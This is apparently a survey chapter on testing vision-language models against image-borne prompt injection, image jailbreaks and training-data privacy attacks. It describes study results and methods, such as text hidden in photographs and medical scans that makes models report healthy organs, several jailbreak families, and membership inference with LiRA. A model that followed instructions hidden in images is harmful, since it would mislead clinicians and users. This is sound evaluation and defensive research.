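Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, wrote instructions onto everyday photographs from COCO and showed them to GPT-4-turbo, an older model. An attack counted as a success if the model produced the attacker's phrase instead of describing the photo. In bright purple lettering, 12 wordings of the instructions succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. When the text was only 20 brightness steps out of 255 lighter than the average color of the area behind it, the best wording succeeded 64% of the time, and at 15 steps it succeeded 52% of the time.

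Size had a sharper effect. In a separate test with purple text, none of 800 attempts worked at the smallest of five sizes, and 38% worked at the largest. The team also used mean squared error to estimate how much the text distorted the picture. This is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values, so it has the same limitation as a norm. The 64% is a success rate at a chosen contrast, and only a test with human viewers would show how many people would miss the text.

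Missing instructions hidden in an image could do serious harm in a hospital. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used one image from each of 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of skin. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

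| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The last column is roughly the difference between the other two. This is a sensible way to score an attack whose result looks like an ordinary mistake, since Reka Core missed two lesions in five even without an attack. The rates combine instructions placed in the typed prompt, in the image itself and in an earlier image, so they don't measure the visual attack alone. The study's 594 attacks also reuse the same 18 images, so they provide weaker evidence than attacks on 594 different images would.

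Faint lettering worked about as well as bold lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of lesions with bold lettering and 14% with faint lettering, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% and 33%. Claude 3 Opus missed 35% without any injection, and its lower rate with faint lettering is probably an effect of the small sample. A transcription test would show whether the Claude models read the faint text but didn't follow it, or couldn't read it.

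### Signs, forms and manuals

Ordinary images often contain commands. An invoice may include instructions to pay within 30 days and quote a reference number, a form may require a signature, and a manual consists mostly of steps to follow. A system that treats every command in an image as an attack would do very well on an injection benchmark but fail at legitimate tasks such as paying bills.

An evaluation therefore needs harmless controls that match the attacks. The tester can prepare each invoice in four versions:

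1. the original, with nothing added;
2. the original with a plain statement, such as the supplier's opening hours;
3. the original with a harmless command, such as a request to quote the reference number;
4. the original with the injected instruction.

The added texts should match in length, size, contrast and position. The second version shows whether any extra text disturbs the model, and the third shows whether the model distinguishes an attack from an ordinary command.

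Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 invoices with injected instructions, 2 of the 100 originals, and 60 of 100 copies with a harmless command added. A tester who used only the originals as controls would report a false-positive rate of 2%. The flagged copies with harmless commands show that the detector mostly reacts to commands, and nearly every real invoice contains some.

The right response to a harmless command depends on the user's request. If the employee asks for a summary, the model should mention the request for a reference number without acting on it. If the employee asks it to pay the invoice according to the terms, it should include the number. The controls need both kinds of request to catch models that act on the command unasked, as well as those that refuse to follow it when the user's request calls for it.

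Some attacks will pass any such test. "Pay the amount to this account" is fraudulent if the account doesn't belong to the supplier, which can't be determined from the image alone. The firm needs to check the account against its own records.

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) show how harmless commands can be used to test whether a model obeys instructions in an image separately from whether it can read them. They wrote 21 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in German, and gave six models one instruction from each pair as typed text and the other as an image. They swapped which instruction went in the image and which came first, so neither wording nor order could explain the result. The models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the typed instruction as the one in the image. When the image contained the only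 instruction, they followed it almost every time, which shows that they could read it.

This result changes how to read the COCO study. Nagaraja and colleagues sent each photograph without a user request, so the injected text had no competing instruction. Their 64% figure probably reflects how often GPT-4-turbo could read the faint text more than how often it would follow that text over a user's request.

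### Turning text into images as a defense

If models are less likely to follow instructions in images than in typed text, developers can use that difference as a defense. Zhang and colleagues convert all untrusted text, such as emails and search results, into images before the model processes it, and leave the user's request as text. The model can still read an email but is less likely to follow instructions in it.

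They tested the defense with automated adaptive attacks and with seven human experts who spent 144 hours on it, then tested six models against every attack that had been found. On a set of banking tasks, attack success fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Gemini had appeared much better protected when tested with fixed attack templates on a wider set of tasks, where attack success fell from 90.0% to 49.2%.

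The conversion lowered success on customer-service tasks by only about one or two percentage points. On programming tasks, two of three models lost 9 to 10 points, because one misread character can spoil an edit to a program. One misread digit also makes a bank account number wrong, so a firm that uses this defense should check account numbers separately.

The defense does not work on content that is already an image, so it can protect the firm from an email but not from a photographed invoice. It may also become less effective as developers change how they train models. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to follow harmless instructions in images, the success rate of image-borne attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers who train models to operate screens may unintentionally cause the same effect.

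### What adaptation does to a low rate

While developing Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind found that fixed tests had limits. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe simulated conversations in which the attacker wants a private detail, such as a passport number. An attack succeeds only if the model calls a function that would send the attacker the correct number. An automated search develops each injection on one set of conversations, and the team scores it on others, since a real attacker doesn't know what the user has been discussing. The injections are text, but the test design would work equally well for images.

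Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks against its predecessor. The team then replayed 1,799 prompts containing old attacks, and the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. But when an adaptive search built new attacks against Gemini 2.5 with no external defenses, the best one succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% in a calendar scenario. The training had included the email function but not the calendar function, which probably explains part of the difference.

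The 18% and the 94.6% are not perfectly comparable, because the 18% comes from replayed attacks covering five functions and the 94.6% from the best attack in one scenario. Still, Shi and colleagues conclude that without adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness. Adding a warning not to reveal private information lowered the 94.6% to 6.2%, although such a warning may also block sharing that the user wants.

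Adaptive attacks are not always stronger than replayed ones. In tests of eight defenses on Gemini 2.0, replayed attacks succeeded more often than adaptive ones in 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defense, possibly because the defense gave the adaptive attack's search a poor signal to follow. A tester should run both and report the higher success rate.

The gap between fixed and adaptive tests also appears with images. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an injected image made a model issue an exact harmful command while the user was asking an unrelated question about a document. Adaptation, with up to 1,600 queries per case, raised the rate from 6% to 47% on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 75% to 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini therefore looked more than 12 times as vulnerable as the other two models in the fixed test, but less than twice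 as vulnerable in the adaptive test.

The query budget also mattered. Successful searches against Claude Opus 4.7 took a median of 17 rounds of 32 candidates each, so a test that stopped after 100 queries would have missed at least half of the successes.

### What the laboratories report

Developers' own results also need details such as the number of attempts, the safeguards in use and the environment tested. In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface and reported the results in the part of its system card on adaptive attackers. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, the rate was 0% over 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

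The two rates at 200 attempts match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the measured benefit of the safeguards may be a difference of only three scenarios. Larger totals, such as 28 or 42, could give the same percentages.

Later Claude models did better. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. On a general injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Mythos 5.1 is the version that Anthropic evaluates without safeguards.

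TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, 3.77% of attack attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when the instruction arrived in outside content. This figure covers emails, web pages, files and code as well as images. When OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, typed its attacks directly, about 0.05% of attempts succeeded.

OpenAI's 3.77% is a success rate per attempt. After 15 independent attempts, the rate could be anywhere from 3.77% to about 44%, depending on how evenly the successes are spread across scenarios, so setting it beside Anthropic's 2.0% doesn't show that the two models are about equally safe.

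## Jailbreaks that use images

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the harm comes from what the model writes. An employee who wants help forging invoices can make the picture as strange as he likes, because he isn't trying to deceive anyone who looks at it. Limits on perturbation norms or legibility therefore make little sense for most of these attacks. Success depends on whether the reply would help a forger, so the tester can't score the attack by checking an account number.

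Most image jailbreaks belong to one of these families:

- **A request rendered as an image.** The attacker puts the words that the model would refuse into a picture, as lettering or a diagram, and types something harmless. This can work if the model learned to refuse mainly from typed examples.
- **A meaning split between image and text.** Neither part is objectionable alone, and the request emerges only when the model combines them. A guard model that screens the two separately can miss it.
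- **An optimized image beside a harmful request.** The attacker types the request openly and adds a picture whose pixels make the model more likely to comply. The search works like the targeted attacks described earlier, with a compliant reply as the target. Hardened encoders such as FARE are designed against only this family.

### Four versions of every request

The success rate of an image attack doesn't show what the image contributed. The same trick might work just as well in typed words, or the model might answer the request without any trick. The tester therefore needs four versions of each goal:

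| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The request, typed plainly | The same strategy, in typed words |
| With an image | The request, shown plainly in a picture | The image attack |

The number of attempts, the randomness settings and the judge stay the same throughout. The difference between the two attacks shows what the image adds. The difference between the two plain versions shows whether the model refuses less when a request arrives as a picture.

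In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) used this design to test three models in seven languages. They drew three samples of 140 harmful prompts and presented each prompt as typed text or as an image of a single line of black text on white. For the attack versions, they added a typed instruction to ignore safeguards. The table gives the percentage of replies that an AI judge labeled harmful.

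| Model and language | Plain text | Text attack | Plain image | Image attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, English | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Slovenian | 2 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Scout, English | 11 | 21 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Slovenian | 5 | 10 | 22 | 29 |
| Qwen2-VL, English | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen2-VL, Slovenian | 9 | 14 | 29 | 26 |

On Llama 4 Scout in English, the success rate was 11% with plain text and 14% with the image attack. The typed instruction raised the rate by 10 percentage points and the picture lowered it by 7, so a tester who compared only the two totals might wrongly attribute the increase to the picture. On GPT-4.1 mini in Slovenian, the picture accounts for the whole increase.

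The rate may be lower with a picture because the model misread the words, rather than because it is more careful with pictures. As with injections, a separate transcription test can distinguish these explanations. The differences between languages may also come from translation, since Derner and Batistič used machine translation and checked only part of it.

Some attacks have no exact equivalent in text. If a request is split between text and an image, the tester can replace the image with a written description. For an optimized image, better controls are the original image without the perturbation and a copy with random noise of the same magnitude.

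### Results that change with the language

A larger study with human raters found no general advantage for images. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) used 363 harmful scenarios, each with a text version and an image version using the same strategy. Human translators translated the prompts into Mexican Spanish, and the team sent the original and translated prompts to four models. Nine native speakers per language rated every reply, producing 52,272 ratings of 5,808 replies. Any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack, which is a low threshold.

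| Model | English, text | English, image | Spanish, text | Spanish, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

Overall, text attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time and image attacks 24.4%. One likely reason the rates are so close is that 211 of the 363 image versions paired a harmless picture with harmful typed text, which a model could refuse like any other typed request. Only 89 put the words inside the picture, as Derner and Batistič did, so the image average is weak evidence about that kind of attack. The study also didn't include plain versions of the requests, so it can compare the two channels but can't show how much either attack raised the success rate.

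Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, and Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. A company in Mexico that chose Qwen Omni over Pixtral Large based on the English results would have picked the more vulnerable model for its Spanish-speaking users. Applying a single correction factor to all the English scores could not have prevented this, because the models ranked differently in Spanish.

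Ford and colleagues also found that role-play and other verbal tricks were less effective in Spanish than in English, while attacks using harmful pictures were more effective. They attribute this to safety training that relies on English feedback, which teaches the model to recognize verbal tricks mainly in English. But a model that recognizes a trick better in English should also resist it better in English, so this explanation seems inconsistent with the finding that verbal tricks were less effective in Spanish.

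The raters are another possible cause. US raters scored all the English replies and Mexican raters all the Spanish ones, so the effect of language can't be separated from that of the panel. Ford and colleagues point out that more lenient raters would have lowered every model's score, whereas Qwen Omni's rose. This rules out uniform leniency, but the panels could still disagree about particular kinds of content. Having bilingual raters score both sets of replies would help settle the question.

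The same scenarios show how an average can hide a change between model generations. In English, the success rate of text attacks fell from 30.1% on GPT-4o to 17.7% on GPT-5, while the rate for image attacks rose from 8.4% to 18.6%. The paper reports that the overall rate fell from 19.2% to 14.7%, but the second figure includes the Spanish results. In English alone it is 18.1%, so the overall English rate barely changed. Changes in the rater panel can also affect such comparisons. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which evaluated eight releases in two phases, used 17 raters in one phase and 12 in the other.

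### AILuminate and the Resilience Gap

MLCommons' AILuminate Jailbreak v0.5, a draft benchmark from October 2025, measures each model against its own baseline. Goel and colleagues define its main figure as follows:

Resilience Gap = safe rate on ordinary hazardous prompts − safe rate under attack

The safe rate is the share of replies that the judge finds harmless. The text baseline has 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories. The image track has 400 prompts in five categories, built from 200 pictures. Each picture comes with a short question or statement that is dangerous only in combination with the picture, such as a question about drinking the bleach shown in a photo.

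MLCommons reports that in text-only tests, none of 39 models kept its baseline score under attack, and the average safe rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. The image tests covered only five models and two attack tactics. In these tests, the average safe rate fell from 83.3% to 58.0%, but one model scored better under attack than at baseline. One tactic worked every time on one model and never on another, so adding or dropping a single model could change the average considerably.

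The image and text tracks use different models, prompts, hazards and tactics, so the larger gap on the image track isn't evidence that images are more dangerous than text. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret to avoid helping misuse, so outsiders can't tell whether a tactic altered the picture or only the typed words. The image track also has no text-only versions of its prompts for comparison.

MLCommons lists further limits of the test. It uses only English and single exchanges, its results are anonymous, and its judge makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. All the tested models have open weights. Goel and colleagues add that the grades don't measure risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

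They planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in February MLCommons (2026) released version 0.7, which still listed tests with images as future work. In June, the results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, still showed the draft's anonymous text results. Version 1.0 does not appear to have come out.

### Why a small gap can mislead

Suppose a tester sends 100 hazardous requests to each of four models, once plainly and once with an attack.

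| Model | Safe, plain | Safe, attacked | Resilience Gap | Safe both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 95 | 3 | 95 |
| B | 45 | 42 | 3 | 42 |
| C | 80 | 78 | 2 | 66 |
| D | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

A and B have the same gap, but only A is robust. B already answers more than half of the plain requests harmfully, so the attack has fewer safe answers to turn harmful. D's gap is ten times B's, but D is safer than B with or without the attack.

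C has the smallest gap because two effects nearly cancel. The attack draws harmful replies to 14 requests that C had handled safely, but it also confuses C into giving harmless replies to 12 requests that it had answered harmfully. A user who tries both versions gets harmful replies to 34 requests, compared with 22 from the attack alone. A report can show this by giving the share of requests that the model handles safely in every version.

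In AILuminate's text results, sexual content had the smallest gap between baseline and under-attack safe rates of the 12 hazard categories, at 6.4 points. It also had the lowest safe rate under attack, 52.9%, down from a baseline of only 59.3%. Readers need both safe rates as well as the gap, and the benchmark publishes all three.

### Scoring how much a reply helps

A binary score treats a vague paragraph about forgery and a complete set of instructions alike. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, instead rate each reply on three scales:

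- harmfulness, from 1 to 10, for how bad the consequences could be;
- intent alignment, from 1 to 5, for how well the reply does what the user asked;
- detail, from 1 to 5, for how little else the user would need to know.

A reply counts as a successful jailbreak only if it scores at least 3 on every scale. For example, a reply on forging invoices that scores 2 for detail, and 5 and 4 on the other scales, would be "borderline" and count as a failure. It would be a complete success if its detail score were 4.

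The separate scores help explain why an attack failed. An attack called MML, which disguises the request and has the model recover it, succeeded on 50.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash but 0.3% of requests to DeepSeek-VL2. DeepSeek-VL2's replies averaged 1.19 for intent alignment, so the model probably couldn't follow the disguised request. When the request was written as ordinary text in an image, the attack succeeded against the same model 44.5% of the time. MML's low success rate is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek-VL2 is safe.

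However, a high average detail score doesn't necessarily mean a model is unsafe, because detail is dangerous only in a harmful reply. Under CS-DJ, an attack that surrounds the request with distracting pictures, GPT-5 had the highest detail score of the five closed models (3.89), but the attack succeeded only 9.7% of the time. Most of that detail must have been in replies that were harmless or didn't do what the user asked.

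OmniSafeBench-MM includes 13 attacks and 15 defenses, which makes it possible to see how narrowly a defense works. These are some of the attack success rates on GPT-4o:

| Defense | Distracting pictures (CS-DJ) | Disguised request (MML) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 56.6% |
| JailGuard | 3.1% | 56.1% |
| QGuard | 18.7% | 0.1% |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.9% | 0.3% |

JailGuard stops most attacks of one kind and almost none of the other, while QGuard does nearly the reverse, so a developer who tested either defense on only one attack could conclude that it was excellent or useless. The attacks are also non-adaptive. In addition, a defense could match QGuard's result on disguised requests by blocking every unusual picture, and only a test that includes harmless pictures would reveal this.

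### What a ready-made collection can measure

Building image attacks takes computation that small teams may not have. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides 47,524 ready-made attacks covering 7,826 harmful goals. The researchers generated the attacks against six open models, then ran a fixed set of about 1,100 from each of five attack families on other models. The table gives average success rates.

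| Model | Optimized image and text (BAP) | Several turns (IDEATOR) | Disguised request (MML) | Flowchart | Distracting pictures (CS-DJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% | 37.8% | 84.6% | 71.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 8.8% | 56.2% | 70.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 32.6% | 2.8% | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 52.6% | 43.4% | 37.0% | 66.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 looks much less safe than its predecessor under the optimized attack but much safer under the disguised one. An inexpensive, repeatable test on fixed inputs is good at detecting such changes.

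The percentages are harder to interpret. CS-DJ succeeded on 78.8% of requests to GPT-5.4 in PHANTOM but only 9.7% of requests to GPT-5 in OmniSafeBench-MM. The models and samples differ, but much of the gap may come from differences in the judge and the definition of success. PHANTOM counts an empty reply as a failed attack, whichever part of the system blocked it.

PHANTOM is a fixed set, though, so it isn't adapted to the model being tested. Opus 4.7's 2.8% could mean that it resists disguised requests in general, or only that it recognizes these particular disguises. An adaptive attacker might do far better, as in the tests of Gemini 2.5.

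A public collection can also become training data. Gallivanone and colleagues offer PHANTOM both for testing models and for training defenses, and a developer who uses it for both may be measuring how well the model has memorized the attacks. Splitting the samples at random wouldn't prevent this, because attacks in one family share a method and many goals are similar. The team removed near-duplicates only above a similarity of 90%, and a threshold of 85% would have flagged another 376 goals. A more demanding split puts some attack families in the training set and others in the test set, with different goals in each.

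MLCommons avoids the problem by keeping its attacks secret, but this means outsiders can't check or repeat the test. Its v0.5 baseline prompts, however, are public. A developer who trained a model only on those prompts could raise the model's baseline score without improving its resistance to attack. The Resilience Gap would then grow even though the model had become no easier to jailbreak.

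## Extraction and privacy attacks

An outsider may want to prove that a developer trained a model on a public jailbreak collection, and people may want to know whether their own photographs or medical scans were used for training. An attacker who can tell whether an item was in the training data may learn something private, such as who took part in a medical study, even if the model never repeats the item.

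Models can also reveal data directly. If an employee gets the invoice reader to disclose another client's bank details, the details may have come from the training data, or a software fault may have leaked them from that client's conversation. Retraining the model would fix only the first problem, so a test has to identify the source.

| What the attacker takes | Access | Natural budget | What counts as success | Harmless comparison |
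|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that an image was in the training data | Replies, ideally with token probabilities | Reference models, candidate images and queries per image | Finding training images with very few false accusations | Similar images that the developer did not train on |
| The training data itself | Replies | Queries and guesses per record | An exact match with a real record | The same queries to a model that never saw the record |
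| Private facts about a person or place in a photo | The photo and the model's replies | A few queries per photo | A correct fact, such as the location to within 1 km | A guess without the photo, or with the clue covered |
| The system's own secrets | Replies | Turns of conversation, or many queries to copy a model | The real hidden prompt, another user's text or a close copy of the model | A guess from public information, or a copy trained without the target's replies |

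### Recovering data, facts and secrets

Data extraction recovers individual training records. Because a VLM outputs text, it can repeat a caption or the wording of a document but not the original pixels. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model memorized the record. For example, the model may have inferred a supplier's address from the supplier's logo.

Planted records, known as canaries, remove this doubt. A tester can add 1,000 made-up invoices to the training data, each with a random six-digit reference number, then show the trained model each invoice with the number covered. With one guess per invoice, random guessing would produce about 0.001 correct answers in total, so even one correct answer is strong evidence of memorization.

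A test on ordinary records can miss the worst cases. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that extraction from language models works well only on the most vulnerable records. An unusual invoice may therefore be extractable even if an attack fails on 100 randomly chosen ones.

Encoders that generate no text can also memorize training data. In *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Bargav Jayaraman, Chuan Guo and Kamalika Chaudhuri tested whether CLIP-style models retained details of training images that the captions didn't mention. They used each caption to find similar public images, then checked whether those images contained the same objects as the training image. They compared the results with those from a model trained on other image-text pairs, and found significant memorization in models trained on as many as 50 million pairs.

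A model can reveal private facts that it never memorized. For example, a photo of an invoice may include the view from the office window, and a model could use that view to work out the address. To test for this, evaluators remove the location data from the file and measure how often the model's guess falls within 1 km or 25 km of the true location. Repeating the test with the window covered shows how much the view contributed. Privacy protections applied during training don't prevent this attack, because the photo may be newer than the training data.

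To confirm that an attack has extracted a hidden prompt, the tester needs the real prompt for comparison, since a model can invent a convincing one. To test for leaks between users, the tester can plant a random string in one account's conversation and try to retrieve it from another. Copying a model takes far more queries, and the copy can be compared with a similar model trained without the target's replies. If the copy agrees with the target on 90% of new images and the other model agrees on 86%, the attack gained only four percentage points.

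### Testing for one image

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The simplest attack measures the model's loss on the record and classifies it as a member if the loss is low, since training lowers the loss on the records it uses. However, a model can also have a low loss on an easy image it wasn't trained on.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, correct for this with a likelihood-ratio attack called LiRA. For an image classifier, it works like this:

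1. **Train reference models.** The attacker trains many similar models, half of them on data that includes the candidate image and half on data that doesn't.
2. **Measure confidence.** For each model, the attacker records the probability p that it gives the correct label, then converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. **Fit two curves.** One describes the models trained on the image, and the other describes the rest.
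4. **Compare.** The attacker queries the target model and divides the height of the first curve at the observed value by the height of the second. A high ratio suggests that the image was in the training data.

Suppose the target model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, or log-odds of 4.6. For an unusual photo, reference models trained on the image average 5 and those trained without it average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is about 27, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy photo, the averages might be 5 and 4.8. The same confidence then gives a ratio of 0.94, which is almost no evidence either way.

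Training the reference models uses the most compute. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most datasets. Training 256 small image classifiers takes about 26 hours at six minutes each, but training even a few large VLMs would be far too expensive for most attackers.

### Why average accuracy misleads

An attack's average accuracy doesn't show whether it can confidently identify anyone. The table assumes 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members and applies the rates Carlini and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled pictures. The last column uses a stricter threshold that wrongly flags only 10 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

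| Attack | Average accuracy | Correct guesses out of 20,000 | Members found with 10 false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Simple loss attack | 59.4% | 11,880 | Fewer than 5 |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 12,760 | 840 |

The loss attack is only about four points less accurate than LiRA, but it cannot confidently identify members. Most of its accuracy comes from recognizing non-members, which have high losses. LiRA's list of 850 names would be almost 99% correct. This is why privacy researchers report the true-positive rate, the share of members found, at a very low false-positive rate. A false positive here is a non-member that the attack labels a member, not a harmless request that a defense blocks.

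The list becomes less reliable if members are rare. With 10,000 members among a million candidates, the same rates would produce 840 correct accusations and 990 false ones, so fewer than half would be right.

Attackers also can't set the threshold perfectly, because they don't know which images the target was trained on. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) set it using only reference models. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers used standard methods to limit overfitting (fitting training data much better than new data). The researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% but got 0.033% on average. If 1% of candidates were members, only about 67% of the images flagged as members would be members.

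Limiting overfitting also weakened the attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 10.3% of members in the original classifiers and 2.7% in the less overfitted ones, which were slightly more accurate on new images. Starting from a pretrained model lowered the share found to 0.5%. But Jebreel and Sánchez found that repeated training runs exposed different members at very low false-positive rates, so testing one run isn't enough to tell which records are safe.

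### Test sets that give the answer away

*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first membership benchmark for VLMs. One part, VL-MIA/Flickr, has 300 member images from COCO and 300 non-member images uploaded to Flickr from January 2024 onward. The other part pairs web images with pictures that DALL-E 2 generated from their captions. The attacker asks the model to describe each image and uses the token probabilities to measure the model's uncertainty.

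They reported an AUC of 0.815 on GPT-4. AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Like accuracy, it is an average measure. The benchmark is also too small to test very low false-positive rates. With 300 non-members, a rate of 0.1% would allow only 0.3 false positives. VLM studies therefore usually report results at 5%, which allows 15.

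The larger problem is that members and non-members come from different sources. COCO's photos date from before 2014, so an attack can separate them from 2024 photos by their age. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested this weakness on eight other datasets with "blind" attacks that never query the target model. The blind attack beat the best published one on every dataset. For LAION-MI, a set of captioned web images, it used only the captions and found 8.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best published attack. The dataset's creators tried to match the two groups but machine-translated the non-members' captions from other languages.

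Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, found the same flaw in the VLM benchmark. An image classifier trained on half of VL-MIA/Flickr reached an AUC of 0.991 on the other half without using a VLM, while the best real attack on LLaVA-1.5 reached 0.666.

They also took the members from both parts of the benchmark and labeled one group as non-members. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on all of these images, so the groups did not differ in membership, but one attack still separated them with an AUC of 0.848. This is strong evidence that the attack was responding to the kind of picture. When Zhu and colleagues instead used COCO's random split into training and test images, no attack exceeded an AUC of 0.60 on any of four VLMs.

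Li and colleagues recognized the danger and created synthetic datasets that testers could split at random before fine-tuning a model. A random split before training is still the cleanest solution, but outsiders can't make one for a model that already exists.

Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) built *OpenLVLM-MIA*, a successor benchmark, around a VLM they trained entirely on public data. It has 1,000 members and 1,000 closely matched non-members for each of three training stages. Ten attacks scored AUCs between 0.407 and 0.527, which Miyamoto and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from guessing.

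The lowest score, 0.407, doesn't fit that description. With 2,000 images, chance typically shifts an AUC by only about 0.013, and reversing the attack's guesses would give 0.593. The score comes from the stage where the two groups were least well matched, and an image-only classifier reached 0.583 there. The attack may therefore have detected the remaining difference between the groups. The recommendation to run an image-only classifier first is sound, and the classifier's score should appear beside every attack's.

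### Where membership inference can still work

The near-chance results show that these attacks are weak, but they don't prove that VLMs leak nothing. None of the attacks used reference models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied LiRA, which does use them, to text models with up to a billion parameters. The attack succeeded, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

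The risk is higher when a developer fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a small dataset, as a firm might do with its clients' invoices. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on charts and documents. AUCs reached 0.61 to 0.65 after ten passes through the data. When the attacker knew the exact training text, they reached 0.75 to 0.79 after only three passes. A supplier could have this advantage if the firm trained its model to transcribe invoices, because the supplier knows the text of its own invoices.

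*Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points to the same risk in robot-control models, which developers often fine-tune many times on small datasets. Attackers may not need token probabilities either. *DistractMIA* (2026) proposes an attack that needs access only to the generated text and uses a public reference set, such as COCO, to choose its settings.

An attacker may also test a whole collection, such as an artist's portfolio. Averaging scores over many images reduces noise. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.55 for single images becomes about 0.90 for independent sets of 100. Zhu and colleagues report marked improvements from this method, but they drew 1,000 overlapping sets from the same small pools of images. A sound test needs sets that don't share images. With 300 images in each pool and no leakage, an ordinary chance difference between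 the pools could produce an AUC of about 0.72 for sets of 100.

### Defenses that protect only the average

A defense can protect most people and still expose one person completely. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data, but nothing about anyone else's. If that person were among the 10,000 members in the earlier example, an attacker would find 0.01% of members, so the system would look almost perfectly private.

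Real models show a similar pattern. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers to measure the risk to each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected about 4% of training images overall, but it detected the most vulnerable image in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The most vulnerable images were often unusual or mislabeled, such as a boat on land.

Training thousands of models for every test is impractical, so one study used 64 models and 500 canaries designed to match the most vulnerable real images. It tested five defenses and found 2 to more than 50 times as much leakage as standard tests showed. One defense, which trained its final model only on synthetic images, looked the most private in the standard test, but the attack found 72.2% of its canaries.

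The attacks also had to suit the defense. A defense called HAMP hides the model's true confidence, so the standard attack, LiRA, found only 2.1% of members. An attack that used only the predicted labels found almost three times as many. As with gradient masking, HAMP hid the signal that LiRA used but did not remove the leak.

Mislabeled pictures are poor canaries for an encoder trained without labels because they reveal little of what it memorized, so Aerni and colleagues used pictures unlike the rest of the training data. For a VLM trained on invoices, good canaries might include rare layouts as well as random account numbers.

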